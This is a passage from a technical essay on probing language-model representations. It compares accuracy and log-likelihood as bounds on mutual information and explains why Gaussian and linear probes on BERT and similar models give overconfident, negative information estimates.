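where a* is the accuracy of a classifier that knows the true probabilities and always picks the most likely label. For two labels the proof is short. If a vector leaves the labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, the best classifier errs with the smaller of the two. The remaining uncertainty is h(p), and this is at least twice the smaller probability. The two quantities are equal when p is 0, 1/2 or 1, and between those points h curves upwards above the straight lines that join them. Averaging over all the vectors gives the result.

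Hellman and Raviv extended the limit to any number of labels by merging two labels at a time, but it can then become very loose. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* points out that it is uninformative when many labels remain equally likely. With 16 such labels, it only limits the error rate to at most 2. Sason and Verdú (2017) list several tighter limits in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*. As long as the best error rate is below one half, the Hellman–Raviv limit can still be reached with any number of labels if each vector either determines the label or leaves two labels equally likely.

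*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) combines the two limits for balanced binary labels. If the best possible accuracy is 90%, the true information is between 0.531 and 0.8 bits. The table gives the range at other accuracies and the information estimate from a probe that, like probe A, always predicts with 99.9% confidence.

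| Accuracy | Least information (bits) | Most information (bits) | Estimate at a stated 99.9% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.40 | −1.99 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.60 | −0.99 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Two representations at opposite ends of the 90% row would differ in how evenly their uncertainty is spread across vectors. In one, every vector leaves a 10% chance that the more likely label is wrong. Sason and Verdú show that Fano's inequality holds with equality under this condition (with more than two labels, the wrong ones must also be equally likely). In the other, 80% of the vectors determine the label and the remaining 20% carry no information about it, so a guess for those vectors is right half the time. Both allow 90% accuracy. The second holds 0.27 bits more information about the label because its vectors also indicate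 which predictions are reliable, which accuracy doesn't measure.

*Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2021) calls classifiers that are equally confident on every example generalists, and those that are certain on some examples and guess on the rest specialists. It proves that, among calibrated classifiers with the same accuracy on balanced binary labels, generalists carry the least information and specialists the most. Combining three independent classifiers with 70% accuracy gives 78% accuracy if they are generalists and 89% if they are specialists, because the combined prediction can follow a specialist that is certain when the others are guessing. Probes on different layers of one network would probably gain less, since their vectors are computed from one another and are far from independent.

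Real classifiers tend to fall between these extremes. *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* (2019) examines a neural network trained to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with about 91% accuracy. The network's guesses alone carried 0.570 bits about the species, almost exactly the Fano bound. Its probabilities, once corrected for overconfidence, carried 0.697 bits, roughly halfway between the Fano bound and the Hellman–Raviv limit of 0.82. Most of the extra information came from coarse differences in confidence, since sorting the pictures into five groups, from "1.9% cat" to "96.7% cat", preserved 99% of the 0.697 bits.

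Accuracy and log loss each give a valid lower bound on the mutual information, so a researcher who has both can use the larger. The same paper describes the bound from log loss as stronger, which was true of the cat and dog network after correction but is not always true. For probe A, accuracy gives 0.531 bits and log loss only 0.002.

The upper limit applies only to the best possible classifier. A trained probe with 90% accuracy may have missed a pattern that would have made it perfect, in which case the vectors hold a full bit of information about the label. *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* gives the extreme example of encrypted images, from which any reasonable network would learn nothing even if the original images completely determined the label. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) found that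 Fano's bound held for every classifier it considered, but the upper limits failed for some that were not designed to minimise errors. One of these had an error rate of 51.4%, which is worse than guessing between two balanced labels.

The upper limit does constrain a calibrated probe, because picking the most likely label is the best use of its probabilities. At 90% accuracy on balanced binary labels, its information estimate can't exceed 0.8 bits. Theorem 2 allows up to 0.9 bits, but a probe could reach that only by giving the wrong label slightly more than 50% probability on every example where it was unsure. A calibrated probe can't do this, because it is right half the time when it gives a label 50% probability.

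Accuracy and log-likelihood can diverge because a probe is more certain on some examples than others, or because it is miscalibrated. On balanced binary labels, uneven certainty can make the log-likelihoods of two calibrated probes with equal accuracy differ by at most 0.32 bits, with the maximum at 80% accuracy. Miscalibration can make the difference arbitrarily large.

### Is accuracy a good proxy?

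Choi and colleagues suspect that accuracy can usually stand in for mutual information, despite the loose limits in their theorem. They tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters, trained on unlabelled recordings in many languages. They cut recordings in six languages into single words, averaged the model's vectors over the duration of each word, and trained probes to identify each word from a set of 76.

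Choi and colleagues compared a linear probe with fine-tuning at each layer. For fine-tuning, they froze the layers up to that point and trained all the later ones to predict the word, so that the rest of the network served as a large, flexible probe. Fine-tuning gave a higher information estimate than the linear probe at every layer, but its accuracy was slightly lower than the linear probe's in the early layers. They concluded that accuracy is a good proxy for mutual information but not equivalent to it.

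The reversal was small, and the two scores otherwise gave similar pictures of the model. But the experiment's design made the scores more likely to agree than they would be for probes that come from different methods or are trained for as long as possible. Choi and colleagues stopped training each probe according to its information estimate on validation data, which tends to end training before overconfidence worsens the log loss much. They also used the same optimiser and learning rate for both kinds of probe. They did not measure calibration, so the reversal could reflect fewer confident errors after fine-tuning, confidence that better matched how hard each word was to identify, or both.

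The limits that Rong and colleagues cite leave room for many exceptions to their claim that higher mutual information almost always leads to higher accuracy. A representation that allows at most 80% accuracy can carry 0.60 bits, while one that allows 90% may carry only 0.53 bits. Meyen and colleagues give an example with a wider gap in accuracy, where specialists are right 70% of the time and generalists about 85%, though both carry 0.4 bits. The limits don't show how often such cases arise, which is an empirical question.

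Accuracy is a reasonable proxy for log-likelihood when the probes have similar calibration and their accuracies are far apart. It is least reliable for small differences, which researchers often want to interpret when they compare neighbouring layers or probe designs. In the early layers of XLS-R, choosing by accuracy would have favoured the linear probe and given a looser bound on the information those layers hold.

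## Gaussian probes of BERT: high accuracy with negative information estimates

The best-documented disagreement between accuracy and log-likelihood comes from studies of BERT published between 2020 and 2023. To find which neurons (the 768 entries in a BERT vector) encode grammatical properties such as number, case and tense, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues designed a probe that can predict a label from any subset of neurons without retraining. In a later comparison, the same kind of probe was right 87% of the time on the full vector, but its normalised information estimate averaged −1,067, where 0 matches guessing from label frequencies.

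### One Gaussian for each label

A linear probe learns a boundary between labels. The Gaussian probe instead learns what the vectors of each label look like. For every label, it fits a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. This has a mean for each neuron and a covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. The probe then uses Bayes' rule to turn these descriptions into probabilities:

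q(y | r) = p(y) f_y(r) / Σ p(u) f_u(r)

Here p(y) is the frequency of label y, f_y(r) is the density of the vector r under label y's Gaussian, and the sum runs over all labels u. Suppose that 27% of nouns are plural and that a vector's density is four times as high under the plural Gaussian as under the singular one. The probability of plural is then (0.27 × 4) / (0.27 × 4 + 0.73), or about 60%.

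Statisticians call this method quadratic discriminant analysis. Its boundaries can be curved, so it can separate two labels whose vectors have the same mean but different spreads, which a linear probe can't do.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose Gaussians because a fitted Gaussian can be used on any subset of the neurons without refitting. The distribution of the remaining neurons is still Gaussian, and its parameters are already in the fitted model. To predict from neurons 5 and 90 alone, we keep those two means and the four entries of the covariance matrix that involve only those neurons. The weights of a linear probe don't have this property. If two neurons carry similar evidence, the probe may split the weight between them, and the right weight for one changes when the other is removed.

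### Selecting neurons by log-likelihood

There are far too many possible subsets to search, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues selected neurons greedily. They started with the single neuron that gave the highest log-likelihood, then added whichever second neuron raised it most, and continued until they had 50. This requires scoring 37,175 subsets for each property. Training a separate neural probe for each subset would have been impractical, but the Gaussian probe needs to be fitted only once.

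They applied the method to 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT, and compared it with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. They fitted the probe on the training data, chose neurons on the validation data, and reported results on the test data. With two neurons, fastText had an average normalised estimate of 0.306, about twice BERT's. With 50 neurons, the gap narrowed to 0.053. They concluded that fastText needs roughly 10 neurons to encode a typical property and BERT about 35.

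For some properties, however, the information estimate began to fall before the selection reached 50 neurons. This decline must come from the probe, because adding a neuron can't reduce the true mutual information. Anyone who knows the true probabilities can ignore the added neuron.

### How a poor fit becomes overconfidence

A simpler probe shows how adding neurons can ruin the probabilities without changing the decisions. Two labels are equally common, and one feature indicates the right label 90% of the time. A probe that uses the feature once should give the indicated label a probability of 90%, for an information estimate of 0.53 bits. If the vector contains ten copies of the feature and the probe treats them as independent evidence, the decisions stay the same because the copies always agree, but the probe's odds become 9^10 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

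| Copies counted as independent | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Information estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 90% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 90% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 90% | −0.58 |
| 10 | 1 − 3 × 10^−10 | 90% | −2.17 |

Each copy adds 3.17 bits to the log-odds and therefore to the penalty for every error. One prediction in ten is wrong, so the estimate eventually falls by 0.32 bits per copy.

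This mistake does not affect the actual Gaussian probe, because its covariance matrix records which neurons vary together and so gives little extra weight to a neuron that nearly duplicates another. The probe is overconfident for other reasons, but their effects also build up as neurons are added.

The main cause is that the values of many neurons do not follow a bell curve. Gaussian densities fall extremely fast away from the mean, because the logarithm of the density drops with the square of the distance. Suppose that on one neuron both singular and plural nouns average 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for singulars and 1 for plurals. A plural noun with a value of 10 is then 5 standard deviations out under the singular Gaussian and 10 under the plural one. The log-odds in favour of singular from this neuron alone are

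(10² − 5²)/2 × 1.443 − 1 = 53 bits

If plural nouns followed a Gaussian, a value this far out would almost never occur. But if their distribution has heavier tails, perhaps one plural in a few hundred has such a value, and the value may be no more typical of singulars than of plurals. The probe still treats it as overwhelming evidence that the noun is singular. If one noun in a hundred causes an error like this, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, while the average log loss rises by about half a bit, more than half the label entropy of the English nouns in the earlier sections.

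Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They reported a pair of fastText neurons that are informative about number in Portuguese but don't look jointly Gaussian. Their probe had not favoured this pair, which they found only by fitting a distribution with heavier tails.

Estimation error adds to the problem. For each label, a Gaussian on the full BERT vector has 296,064 parameters, nearly all of them in the covariance matrix, and many labels have only a few hundred or a few thousand training words. Computing densities requires inverting this matrix, which magnifies errors in the directions where the vectors vary least. Even when the data are perfectly Gaussian, inverting an ordinary covariance matrix estimated from 2,000 examples of 768 neurons overstates squared distances by about 60% on average.

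With fewer examples than neurons, the ordinary estimate can't be inverted at all. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore combined the data with a prior and used the single most probable parameter values. This makes the matrix invertible, but it also makes the Gaussians too narrow. With N training examples of a label and d neurons, their formulas give each neuron a variance of approximately

(N + 1) / (N + 2d + 4)

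times its variance in the sample. For BERT, d is 768, so 10,000 examples give 87% of the sample variance, 1,540 give about half, and 200 give only 12%. Because the probe is fitted once on all 768 neurons, the same reduction applies when it uses just one or two of them.

Narrower Gaussians make a probe more confident. If the variances for two labels both shrink to half their proper size, the evidence from the vector doubles on the log-odds scale. When the labels are equally common and their covariances are equal, the probe makes the same decisions, but with more confidence.

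Fitting the Gaussian probe does not correct these errors, because the probe is fitted to each label's vectors separately, without comparing its label probabilities with the true labels. The researcher uses log-likelihood only later, to choose neurons. Logistic regression, by contrast, is trained on log loss, so a confident error on the training data pushes its weights towards more moderate predictions.

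### The comparison with linear probes

In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) developed a probe that handles any subset of neurons without assuming that the vectors are Gaussian. It is a linear probe trained on randomly chosen subsets, so that one set of weights works reasonably well for all of them. One version is called the conditional Poisson probe, after the scheme used to sample the subsets. They compared it with the Gaussian probe on 29 pairs of a language and a grammatical property, using 100 random subsets of neurons for each subset size. For the full vector, the table below also shows results for an ordinary linear probe.

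| Neurons | Probe | Mean accuracy | Mean normalised information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Gaussian | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| 50 | Conditional Poisson | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 768 | Gaussian | 0.87 | −1,067 |
| 768 | Linear | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With 50 neurons, the two scores rank the probes in opposite orders. The Gaussian probe is seven percentage points more accurate, yet its log loss is on average more than twice the label entropy. Its accuracy and the other probe's information estimate both suggest that 50 random neurons reveal something about grammar, but a researcher who saw only the Gaussian probe's information estimate of −1.20 might conclude that they reveal nothing.

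With all 768 neurons, the linear probe has better accuracy and log-likelihood than the Gaussian probe. The Gaussian probe's poor fit now also makes some of its decisions wrong. Its accuracy is still only somewhat lower than the linear probe's, but its log-likelihood is more than a thousand times worse than that of guessing from label frequencies.

The Gaussian probe's estimates have large standard deviations, and at 50 neurons the conditional Poisson probe beat it in only 58% of the experiments. The Gaussian probe did at least as well in the other 42%, which would be impossible if most of its estimates were near −1.20 and most of the Poisson probe's were near 0.18. A minority of very low estimates must therefore account for much of the Gaussian probe's low mean. For example, if nine probes in ten had an estimate of 0.18, an estimate of −13.6 for the tenth would bring the average down to −1.20.

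A normalised estimate can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so good results can't offset bad ones of this size. The average for the full vector is especially fragile because there is only one subset of 768 neurons, and so only one Gaussian probe for each of the 29 pairs. A few of these probes could account for almost the whole average. A median would describe the typical probe better, since the mean mostly reflects how bad the worst ones are.

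An undated working note on the two methods, *Flexible vs QDA trainer*, describes the same pattern in individual languages (QDA is quadratic discriminant analysis, the Gaussian probe). For English number, the Gaussian probe's information estimate fell as neurons were added and became very negative on the full vector, but its accuracy did not drop. For Polish and Finnish case, the estimate fell more steeply. Accuracy was mostly unaffected below 100 neurons, though the linear probe did better on the full vector. For Portuguese gender, the two probes' curves were close, and the decline was milder. The note attributes the falling estimates to neurons that the probe models so poorly that it is "overconfident and wrong".

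The note also reports that, with fewer than about 50 neurons, the Gaussian probe sometimes did better than the linear one, probably because its boundaries are curved. This fits the 58% figure and suggests the method works well when most of the neurons it uses are close to Gaussian.

### How bad the errors must be

To see what an estimate of −1,067 involves, suppose that it came from a single probe with 87% accuracy on two equally common labels. The label entropy is then 1 bit, so the average log loss is 1,068 bits. A correct prediction between two labels costs at most 1 bit, so almost the entire loss comes from the 13% of predictions that are wrong. Their average penalty is

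1,068 / 0.13 ≈ 8,200 bits

This corresponds to a probability of about 10^−2,470 for the true label, and averages 10.7 bits of misleading evidence from each of the vector's 768 neurons. The repeated-evidence probe would have an estimate of only −242 bits even if it counted its 90% feature 768 times.

The same calculation gives a much more ordinary result for 50 neurons. The estimate of −1.20 corresponds to a log loss of 2.20 bits, and at 80% accuracy the errors average between 7 and 11 bits each. When the probe is wrong, it typically gives the true label a probability between 1 in 128 and 1 in 2,048. Overconfident classifiers often make errors like these, which are enough to make the estimate negative.

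Both calculations treat an average over many language–property pairs as one probe, so they show only the scale of the errors. The result also depends heavily on software. A standard double-precision number can't represent a probability as small as 10^−2,470, so a program has to work with logarithms throughout to obtain such a penalty. With the floor of 10^−15 mentioned earlier, no penalty could exceed about 50 bits, and the same probe would have an estimate of about −5.5 instead of −1,067.

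Neither figure measures the information in BERT's vectors. With two balanced labels, 87% accuracy implies at least 0.44 bits of information about the label by the Fano bound, and the linear probe's normalised estimate of 0.78 is direct evidence that the information in the full vectors is well above zero.

### Does accuracy escape the problem?

The results so far might suggest scoring Gaussian probes by accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared the Gaussian probe with a linear one in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT, covering 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They measured each probe's accuracy as they gave it more neurons, ordered in several ways, including at random and from worst to best.

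In one group of combinations, the Gaussian probe's accuracy levelled off early or fell as neurons were added, sometimes to below the majority baseline. In this group, the linear probe did better with randomly ordered neurons than the Gaussian probe did with its own selection. A badly fitted probe can make more errors, which lowers its accuracy even though each error counts as only one wrong answer.

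In another group, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a poor ordering than the linear probe was with a good one. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this partly to memorisation. They used the same kind of random-label control as Li and Subramani and found that, once the probes had enough neurons, the gap in accuracy between real and random labels was smaller for the Gaussian probe in all combinations. This suggests that the Gaussian probe relied more on recognising words, so its higher accuracy on some tasks may overstate how well it captures grammar.

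Despite these problems, the Gaussian probe's first choices of neurons were good. When the linear probe was limited to a few neurons, it was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's choices than with the neurons ranked highest by its own weights. The Gaussian probe is still available in NeuroX, a toolkit for analysing neurons, so how it fails still matters to anyone who uses it with many neurons.

### Continuing after log-likelihood falls

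Torroba Hennigen and colleagues knew that confident errors affected their scores and responded in two ways. First, they kept selecting neurons after log-likelihood had begun to fall. They reasoned in a footnote that these later neurons may be informative but contain noise or outliers.

This avoids stopping too early, but it does not change how the next neuron is chosen. Suppose that, on 1,000 validation words, adding one neuron would correct 20 errors with a log loss of 5 bits each and introduce one new error with a log loss of 150 bits. Accuracy would rise by 1.9 percentage points, but total log loss would also rise by about 50 bits. The method would first select a neuron that changes nothing, because its log-likelihood would be better, and the informative neuron might never be among the 50.

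Antverg and Belinkov make the same criticism. An informative neuron that is not Gaussian is unlikely to improve the probe's performance, so a method that selects by performance misses it. They conclude that the Gaussian method finds some highly informative neurons and misses others. The framework also allows selecting neurons by accuracy, which would make the choice less sensitive to outliers but would miss any neuron that makes correct predictions more certain without changing an answer.

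### Reporting the running maximum

The second response was to report the best score so far. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues define the lower-bound mutual information (LBMI) of a set of neurons as the highest information estimate for any of its subsets. Lower-bound accuracy (LBA) is the equivalent for accuracy. Because fifty neurons have about 10^15 subsets, the researchers take the maximum over only the sequence of sets that greedy selection produces. Their main results use LBMI divided by the label entropy.

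The reasoning behind both measures is sound, even when the estimate for a larger set of neurons is negative. If five neurons provide at least 0.4 bits about a label, 50 neurons that include those five must provide at least as much. Similarly, the best possible classifier can't become less accurate when it receives more neurons, because it can ignore the new ones.

But with the running maximum, a curve that rises until the tenth neuron and then stays flat could mean either that the other neurons add no information or that they add some and the probe's overconfidence cancels it out. This affects the conclusion that BERT needs about 35 neurons for a typical property, because the evidence shows that a small set of neurons holds a certain amount of information, but not that the remaining neurons add little.

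Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also found that the Gaussian probe's accuracy on the full vector was barely higher than its LBA at 50 neurons. This doesn't show that 50 neurons are nearly enough, because the Gaussian probe performs worst on the full vector. In the later comparison, the linear probe was eight percentage points more accurate on the full vector, so the Gaussian probe was missing usable information. The 2020 paper plots the falling estimates alongside the running maximum for grammatical case in five languages. Showing both curves for every property would let readers see where the probe had stopped working.

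Picking the best probe on the same data used to report its score also biases that score upward. Suppose 50 probes each have an expected information estimate of 0.50 bits and are tested on 1,000 words. If the per-word penalties have a standard deviation of 1 bit, each measured estimate will typically be off by about 0.03 bits. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 50 estimates would average 0.57 bits.

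The actual bias is likely to be smaller, because successive sets share most of their neurons and are tested on the same words, so their errors tend to be similar. Confident errors increase the bias by making the penalties more variable. Choosing the number of neurons on the validation data and reporting only the chosen set's test score would remove the bias. The 2020 paper used validation data to choose which neurons to add, but taking the maximum over the test scores afterwards still introduces bias.

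*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) later went further and used test data to choose the neurons themselves. It used the linear latent-variable probe to find the 50 most informative neurons for 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages, selecting them by log-likelihood on the test set. Information estimates for those neurons on the test set would therefore be too high. The study mainly tested whether different languages use the same neurons, comparing the overlap with what random selection would produce. There is no obvious reason for neurons selected by chance in one language to match those selected by chance in another, so the overestimate does less damage to conclusions about overlap than it would to an estimate of mutual information.

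### Taking the better of two probes

*Flexible vs QDA trainer* proposes computing both a Gaussian and a linear estimate for every number of neurons and reporting the higher one, following Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the best available probe. In practice, this would mostly mean using the Gaussian probe for small sets of neurons and the linear probe for large ones. Choosing the higher test score would bias the estimate upward only slightly, because there are just two candidates, and choosing on validation data would avoid that bias.

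Of the three responses, this one does the most to improve the estimate itself. On the full vector, it would replace −1,067 with 0.78, whereas a running maximum can only reuse an estimate the Gaussian probe reached with fewer neurons. This response still can't detect information that both probes miss. It also makes properties harder to compare, because the estimate for one might come from a probe with a curved boundary and the estimate for another from a probe with a straight one. A difference between the two might then reflect which probe fit each property, rather than how much information the vectors contain.

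None of these responses corrects the Gaussian probe's probabilities. Temperature scaling would correct them, without changing the probe's decisions, by dividing all the log-odds by a constant fitted on separate data.

### The opposite failure in Latin

In the Latin results mentioned earlier, accuracy was the misleading score. The Gaussian probe's accuracy of 65% only matched the majority baseline, and the probe's normalised information estimate was close to zero. We can reconstruct the baseline from the label counts in the 2020 paper's appendix.

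| Latin property | Labels | Share of the most common label in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 2 | 84% |
| Person | 2 | 79% |
| Aspect | 2 | 77% |
| Number | 2 | 74% |
| Tense | 2 | 54% |
| Gender | 3 | 50% |
| Case | 5 | 37% |

These shares average 65%. The information estimate has a built-in baseline, so a reader can recognise a useless probe without looking up label frequencies. But accuracy minus the majority baseline would also have been close to zero, so the Latin results don't show that log-likelihood is more informative than accuracy reported with that baseline.

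The near-zero estimate also does not show that BERT's vectors lack information about Latin grammar, because the Latin training data were small. Of the 18 labels in the table, 17 had fewer than 1,400 training words, and the imperfective aspect had only 138. By the formula given earlier, the probe's Gaussians for those 17 labels have less than half the variance of the training data, and the Gaussian for the imperfective has only 8% of it.

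Overconfidence on this scale can reduce the information estimate for a weak signal to zero or below. When a neuron provides only slight evidence about two equally common labels, multiplying the correct log-odds by k multiplies the information estimate by approximately 2k − k². This factor is zero at k = 2, which corresponds to halving the variances. For larger k, the estimate is negative, even though the neuron is informative and the probe still makes the best possible decisions.

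The reduction also differs between labels, which can distort decisions. The perfective aspect had 689 training words, so its fitted variances are 31% of those in the data, nearly four times the share for the imperfective. Even if both aspects had the same distribution on a neuron, values near the mean would count towards the imperfective and values far from it towards the perfective. Such errors could lower accuracy towards the baseline as well as reduce the information estimate. The published averages don't show how much of the Latin result comes from this.

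Later work found usable information in BERT's vectors. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) trained small neural probes on 247 tasks in 42 languages, including nine tasks in Latin, with 2,000 training examples per task. Predicting the case of Latin adjectives was among the ten hardest tasks, but the probe on multilingual BERT still reached 69.7% accuracy. No label was more than three times as common as another, so if this task included at least three cases, always giving the same answer could be right at most 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the letters of the same sentences reached 63.0%, so BERT's vectors seem to have contributed something beyond what could be learned from the examples alone.

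The two studies are not directly comparable, because Acs and colleagues combined all of BERT's layers and used more Latin text, while the 2020 study used only the last layer. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the vectors rather than the probes. Still, the later result makes it unlikely that multilingual BERT encodes nothing about Latin grammar, which a reader might have concluded from an estimate of zero.

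## Why linear and neural probes become overconfident

Logistic regression, unlike the Gaussian probe, minimises log loss directly, but only on the training examples. When the activation vectors have many dimensions and there are few examples, a linear probe can keep lowering its training loss only by making its predictions more confident. Its wrong predictions on new examples then become more confident too.

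### Weights that never stop growing

Training examples with two labels are linearly separable if some linear probe classifies all of them correctly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that separability is very likely when the vectors have far more dimensions than there are examples. A classical counting argument shows that even examples with random labels are usually separable until there are about two examples per dimension, or about 8,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-entry vectors.

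Doubling a probe's weights doubles all its log-odds. If the probe classifies a training word correctly with log-odds of 5 bits, doubling the weights cuts the penalty for that word from 0.044 bits to 0.0014. For a held-out word equally far on the wrong side of the boundary, the penalty rises from 5 bits to 10. The held-out word plays no part in training, so once the probe has separated the training data, larger weights always reduce the training loss, and no finite set of weights minimises it.

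Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. After many steps of gradient descent without regularisation, they are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ ln t

Here t is the number of steps, and ŵ is the max-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. ŵ is scaled so that those examples get a score of 1 in favour of the correct label. The weights grow slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so each further increase takes many more steps than the last.

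The formula implies that if a held-out word lies as far on the wrong side of the boundary as the nearest training words lie on the right side, the probe's log-odds for the wrong label are about ln t nats, or log₂ t bits. Every doubling of the training time therefore adds about one bit to that word's log loss, while the training loss halves. If 10% of held-out words are like this one, ten doublings add about one bit to the average log loss, which equals the entropy of two balanced labels.

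Accuracy may improve in the meantime. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it towards the max-margin direction, and the rotation can correct some held-out errors. But Soudry and colleagues prove that validation loss grows at least logarithmically if the max-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example. Their theorem covers plain gradient descent. Adam, a common alternative, can settle on a different boundary, but it too must enlarge the weights to drive the training loss to zero.

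### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Logistic regression can become overconfident even when the classes are not separable. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* proves this for a case that should favour logistic regression, where a logistic model generated the labels and there are many more examples than weights. The fitted classifier is still overconfident at every predicted probability above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, no regularisation, and d and n that grow together.

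Probes become overconfident because their fitted weights contain noise. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and the fitted weights equal it plus a perpendicular error of length 0.5. The error adds variation to the scores that is unrelated to the label but affects the probe's probabilities as if it were evidence. When the probe assigns a label 90% probability, that label is correct only about 84% of the time. By the paper's formulas, an error of roughly this size arises with 20 examples per weight.

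Simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples closely matched the theory. Logistic regression was also overconfident on real images when trained on 25,000 pictures of five kinds of object, with 3,072 pixel values per picture. However, the same paper constructs an alternative to the sigmoid function that makes the model slightly underconfident at predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51, so overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable.

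Noisy weights add little log loss. By a standard large-sample approximation, estimating d weights from n examples raises the expected held-out loss by d/(2n) nats, or 0.72 × d/n bits. With 20 examples per weight, that is 0.04 bits. Noisy weights can therefore explain mild overconfidence in a probe with many examples per weight, but a log loss above the label entropy usually has a stronger cause, such as separable data.

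### Neural networks and the choice of when to stop

A 2017 study by Guo and colleagues made the same pattern well known in neural classifiers. The classifier whose error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss worsened was their 110-layer network for sorting images into 100 categories. Both scores improved sharply when the researchers cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and they diverged only after that. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence.

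Soudry and colleagues published a longer record of the same effect in a smaller network trained on images from ten categories. The table shows their log losses, converted from nats.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.75 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 1.11 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.46 |
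| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.70 |

Between the first and last rows, the network's errors fell by 28%, but its log loss more than doubled. With ten balanced categories, the label entropy is 3.32 bits, so the information estimate fell from 2.57 bits to 1.62.

Researchers often use early stopping, which means ending training when the validation score is at its best. Here, log loss would select epoch 50, and accuracy would select one of the last two rows. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error rate, because a rising loss may reflect only larger weights. That is sensible for someone who wants correct answers, but it selects a probe with an unnecessarily poor log loss, which loosens the bound on mutual information.

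The epoch with the lowest log loss is not always the best place to stop training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits an image classifier's validation loss at every epoch into miscalibration and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the classifier's probabilities. In the notation used earlier, refinement error equals H(Y) − I(Y;S). The two parts reached their minimums at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss was best for neither. A researcher who plans to correct the probabilities afterwards should therefore stop when refinement error is lowest, even if the raw log loss has already begun to rise.

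Guo and colleagues' finding no longer describes all large networks. Berta and colleagues cite later evidence that models which see each training example only once are often well calibrated. Miscalibration remains common when models train on the same data many times, which is how researchers usually fit probes. A probe can therefore be badly overconfident even if the language model it probes is not.

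### Regularisation and probe size

The standard remedy is a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. The training objective then reaches its minimum at finite weights, because beyond some point longer weights add more to the penalty than they remove from the loss. A very strong penalty shrinks the scores towards zero and makes the probe underconfident.

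The default L2 penalty may do little to restrain a probe with thousands of features. In scikit-learn, a Python library, the constant C sets the strength of the penalty, with smaller values giving a stronger one, and its default is 1. With that default, a four-label probe trained on 2,048 features, each rescaled to a variance of 1, would give each training example's label a probability of about 99.7% if the vectors of different examples were uncorrelated. Real activations are correlated, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a probe described as "L2-regularised" can still give its training labels probabilities close to 1.

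Choosing the penalty that gives the best accuracy does not solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by predicted probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. As they increased weight decay, the ECE kept falling well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Berta and colleagues prove that, in regularised logistic regression, calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalty strengths.

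Bigger classifiers have more ways to fit the training labels. Guo and colleagues found that making a network deeper or wider substantially raised its ECE, even when it lowered the error rate. But calibration does not always worsen steadily with size. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reports that miscalibration in the models it studied peaked near the size at which a model could just fit all its training data.

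### Wrong labels and outliers

A few wrong labels in the training data can make a small probe less confident. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the probe has too few weights to fit them, each wrong label adds to the loss, and adds more as the probe becomes more confident. The loss is then lowest when the probe assigns a probability of about 99% rather than 99.99%. A probe with thousands of weights can fit the wrong labels too, so they no longer limit its confidence. They can also distort its boundary, because late in training the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples nearest to the boundary, which are likely to include mislabelled ones.

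Wrong labels in the test data make correct, confident predictions look like errors. Suppose a probe always assigns 99.9% probability to the correct answer, but 2% of the test labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is 98%, and the wrong labels add 0.20 bits to its log loss. With 99.9999% confidence, they would add 0.40 bits.

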